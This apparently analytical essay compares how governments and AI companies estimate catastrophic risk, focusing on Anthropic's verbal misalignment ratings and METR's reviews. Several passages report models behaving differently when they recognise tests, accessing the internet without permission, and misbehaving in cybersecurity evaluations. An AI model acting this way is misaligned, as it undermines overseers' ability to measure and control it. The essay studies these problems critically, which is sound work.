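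In its defence, the government says it cannot predict exactly how a risk will unfold, so it prepares for consequences that many risks share. A national power cut would quickly disrupt water, transport and communications whatever its cause, and stockpiles and response teams are useful in many emergencies. This is close to the approach of Liu, Lauta and Maas, who wanted researchers to look for weaknesses before asking which hazard would strike. Preparing this way also makes a mistaken probability estimate less harmful, as long as the measures are useful against several dangers.

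Several of this year's changes respond to past events. Officials added a "digital resilience failure" after the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, and revised the entry on power cuts using lessons from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Learning from such events is sensible, but officials have no similar prompt to consider a catastrophe without precedent, which is why Currie wants researchers to search more widely.

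Officials treat AI mainly as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes security or prosperity, and they assess chronic risks by a separate method. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the government kept all risks under review and already listed AI as a chronic risk (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The guide published in July still lists it that way, and none of the new entries it describes is about loss of control. If control could be lost suddenly, the risk would belong in the "acute" category instead, which officials reserve for events that require an emergency response.

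The researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson argued in 2023 that national assessments should look further ahead and involve more experts and members of the public. A longer period would make rare dangers more visible. An event with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year has about a 0.5% chance within five years but a 9.5% chance within a century. But officials would then have to assume that the annual risk stays the same for decades, which is reasonable for volcanoes but not for AI.

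### The American assessment and the United Nations

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate an expert assessment. The act defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that results in human extinction (Pielke 2024, in *Global Existential Risks*). This is narrower than Bostrom's definition because it leaves out takeovers and permanent collapses that people survive. An estimate based on the act's definition would therefore not be comparable with Ord's estimate of one in six.

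Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, who work with RAND, wrote the assessment, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, which the department published in the autumn of 2024. According to New Space Economy's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, it covers six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

Willis and colleagues estimated likelihoods and consequences only "where feasible", according to a description on the bookseller Menrva Books' site. Such estimates are much easier to make for asteroids and supervolcanoes than for AI, but officials would need them for all six hazards to rank the hazards by probability. In 2026, RAND researchers went further and advised using forecasts about AI to organise scenarios rather than as estimates to plan around.

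For every hazard, Willis and colleagues also describe the causes, the uncertainties, ways to reduce the danger and whether the risk is likely to change over the next decade. This last judgment is still about probability, but it is easier to make than a numerical estimate, because a researcher can say that the risk of nuclear war is rising without knowing whether it started at 0.1% or 1% a year. Officials can conclude from it that a problem needs more attention than before, but not whether it needs more than another problem.

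International bodies have mostly asked for better scenarios. In 2023 the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction said that governments needed to model how one disaster leads to another, and to understand extreme scenarios better so they could improve their preparations, including for unknown risks. In the Pact for the Future, which UN members adopted in September 2024, governments warned of "rising catastrophic and existential risks" without giving a probability. Nearly 200 countries could agree to that phrase partly because it did not commit them to a figure or to a view about which danger is worst.

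### What the European Union accepts as an estimate

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more explicit about estimation. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety and security chapter agree to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm from each "systemic risk". They must always consider four such risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

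The code lets each company choose the form of its estimate. A company can comply by calling a risk "moderate", by combining an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact, or by giving a percentage range and a range of damage in euros. This flexibility is understandable, because a company forced to give a percentage for loss of control might make one up. But regulators who receive "moderate" from one company and 2–5% from another cannot tell which company's model is more dangerous.

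Companies must also decide in advance which levels of risk they will accept. Under the code, they should define these levels mainly by what a model can do, and make them measurable. Testing whether a model can help a novice make a known weapon is far easier than estimating how many people will die as a result.

Some researchers want companies to set limits on the risk itself. In May 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark urged them to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent AI before building one, as physicists had calculated the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. A limit of this kind would tell a company how good its safeguards have to be. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, and an unprotected model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing one. If s is the share of the danger that the safeguards remove, then

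0.01 × (1 − s) ≤ 0.0001,

so s must be at least 99%. If the unprotected risk is really 1 in 10, the safeguards must remove 99.9%, so a tenfold mistake in one estimate means that ten times as much danger gets through.

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a compromise in 2024. Companies would choose an acceptable level of risk, use it to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous, and then base most decisions on tests for those capabilities. Uncertain probability estimates would still affect where the limits are, but companies would not have to repeat them for each model release.

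### How Anthropic reaches a rating of "low"

Anthropic rates catastrophic risks in words. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for February rates the risk from sabotage by its own models and from help with known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rates the risk from the automation of research as "very low", and the risk from help with new chemical or biological weapons as low "but with substantial uncertainty".

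The few numbers in the same report describe relative changes in risk. Anthropic considers sabotage a priority because it might raise the chance of a global catastrophe by 50% or more relative to its previous level. A 50% increase would add 0.5 percentage points to a 1% chance and 5 points to a 10% chance. The company also concludes that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test", because it rates the risks as low and sees benefits in remaining a leading AI developer. A reader who has only those ratings cannot repeat this calculation, although they could repeat Shulman and Thornley's.

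The risk rating for sabotage, a category that Anthropic later called misalignment, has risen since February. In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June, a document about Mythos 5 rated the risk as "low" in its summary but "very low" in its main text, and Anthropic (2026) later corrected the summary. The error was small, but it would have been easier to notice if the ratings had been numbers, such as 1% and 0.1%.

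In August Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, attributes the change to greater uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The rating was still "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

The argument behind these later ratings is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August. The company defines misalignment as a process within the model that affects, or could affect, what it does and that a fully informed, reasonable person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. It then divides the risk into three kinds of misalignment. For each kind,

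risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

This has the structure of a quantitative model, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that it is true by definition. Anthropic fills in most of the terms with words:

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgment | Chance that safeguards prevent catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
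| Known | expected harm is low | likely |
| Unknown and severe, in many situations | very unlikely to exist | somewhat likely |
| Unknown and severe, in particular situations | expected harm is low | likely |

Readers have to assign their own numbers to verbal probabilities before they can multiply them. If "very unlikely" means 0–10%, as it does for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and safeguards would fail 40% of the time, the middle row implies a 0–4% chance of harm that safeguards don't prevent. A reader could reasonably consider the bottom of that range negligible and the top alarming.

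Anthropic's argument also depends heavily on the claim that its models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they are doing. The company acknowledges that many of its other conclusions would fail if this claim were false. Suppose three conclusions each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. But if there is a 5% chance that the models can hide their behaviour, and all three conclusions would then be wrong, the chance rises to at least 5%. Fouchier's estimate for laboratory accidents had a similar weakness, because one unnoticed exposure could make several precautions fail at once.

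Anthropic's claims about misalignment that nobody engineered would support a rating of "very low" for that part of the risk, but the company chose "low" because its uncertainty had grown. This adjusts a verbal rating in the way that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg recommend adjusting calculated risks. Mowshowitz agrees with the more cautious rating. He adds that the overall rating could not have been below "low", because Anthropic also rates the separate risk of deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". But he doubts several of the company's claims. In particular, he argues that safeguards are unlikely to stop misalignment nobody has detected. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem, because in one evaluation its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and the company found out only when it reviewed old records after incidents at OpenAI.

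### Measured behaviour and the verbal rating

Many of the measurements behind the ratings are precise. When Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.2 could help design new biological weapons, graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model. No team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The company concluded that the model had not reached its threshold for such weapons. Mowshowitz agrees with that conclusion but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what score would have changed it, and he describes these judgments as "a function of vibes".

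Tests can also mislead if a model recognises them. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during an automated audit and judged that in 43% of transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a significant choice. The figure for Opus 5, an earlier model, was 32%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, including whether it makes it better or worse.

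If the model never misbehaves in the 43% of tests where it reacts to being tested, but misbehaves at its normal rate, m, in the other 57%, the audit will find a rate of 0.57m. The true rate is then about 1.75 times the measured one. An error of this size would hardly affect a rating as broad as "low". But the calculation assumes the two groups of tests are otherwise alike. If the tests that offer the best opportunities for serious harm are also the easiest to recognise, the audit could miss the most dangerous behaviour almost entirely.

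The rating covers only Anthropic's current models. In September a senior researcher at the company put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). That estimate is consistent with Mythos 5.2 being safe enough to release, if most of the danger comes from more capable models. A reader who sees only the word "low" could easily think it describes the risk from AI in general.

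### A numerical threshold under review

Anthropic's policy sets a numerical threshold for the automation of AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is a plausible cause. The threshold measures the pace of research, not the probability of catastrophe, so it works as an early warning.

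In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR had read. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

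The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement. If the true figure is equally likely to be anywhere from 1.67 to 2.27, it has a 45% chance (0.27/0.60) of exceeding two. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was therefore presented as a finding when it was nearly as likely to be false as true. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

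METR had raised different objections to the February report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). It questioned survey evidence because people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions, and it argued that AI could greatly accelerate research long before automating all of it. The threshold addresses the second objection because it covers any sufficiently large acceleration, whether or not people are still involved.

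Anthropic's position shifted during the autumn. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that internal measures did not show a sustained doubling due to AI. In a securities filing in early November, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The same week, METR estimated that the pace was about twice what it had been, and Cotra concluded from this estimate that Anthropic had already passed the threshold.

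This dispute was unusually productive because Anthropic had committed itself to a number. METR could recalculate it, which would have been impossible with a rating such as "low", and outsiders could see what the two sides disagreed about. But the public could not check the figures the way three separate centres checked the path of asteroid 2024 YR4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

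Reviewers also depend on the company for access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the internal report, and Anthropic could veto the review's publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Thresholds also depend on companies' willingness to keep them. In 2026, Anthropic revised its definitions for automated research and new biological weapons. Mowshowitz finds the first revision acceptable but worries that the second considers only whether a model can replace scarce human experts, because there may be other ways to develop a new weapon. He expects AI companies to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, though he thinks their release decisions have been good so far. By contrast, when astronomers revised the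 Torino scale for asteroids, they changed only its wording.

### Whether these assessments improve decisions

Published assessments are good evidence of which methods institutions have adopted, but weak evidence that those methods work. Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" and soon afterwards released Mythos 5.1, limiting direct access to approved users. The risk may still have been acceptable, or no rating the company was likely to give may have been enough to stop the release. Outsiders would learn more from a case where a rating led the company to delay or cancel a model it wanted to sell.

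In July 2024 the public inquiry into Covid-19 concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had long ranked pandemic influenza among the gravest risks to the country before 2020, so the risk register had identified the right kind of danger. But they had planned around a single worst-case influenza scenario, and had thought more about coping with its effects than about preventing the disease from spreading. They had expected a new disease of another kind to be much less serious.

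A more accurate probability would not have corrected the plans, because their error was about what would happen in a pandemic, not how likely one was. The inquiry recommended that officials consider a wider range of scenarios. The 2026 guide now includes a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen and says that the share of the population falling ill could be above or below half. But it still describes a single reasonable worst case for that pandemic, so planners who want to know how well their preparations would work against a slower or deadlier disease have to write those scenarios themselves.
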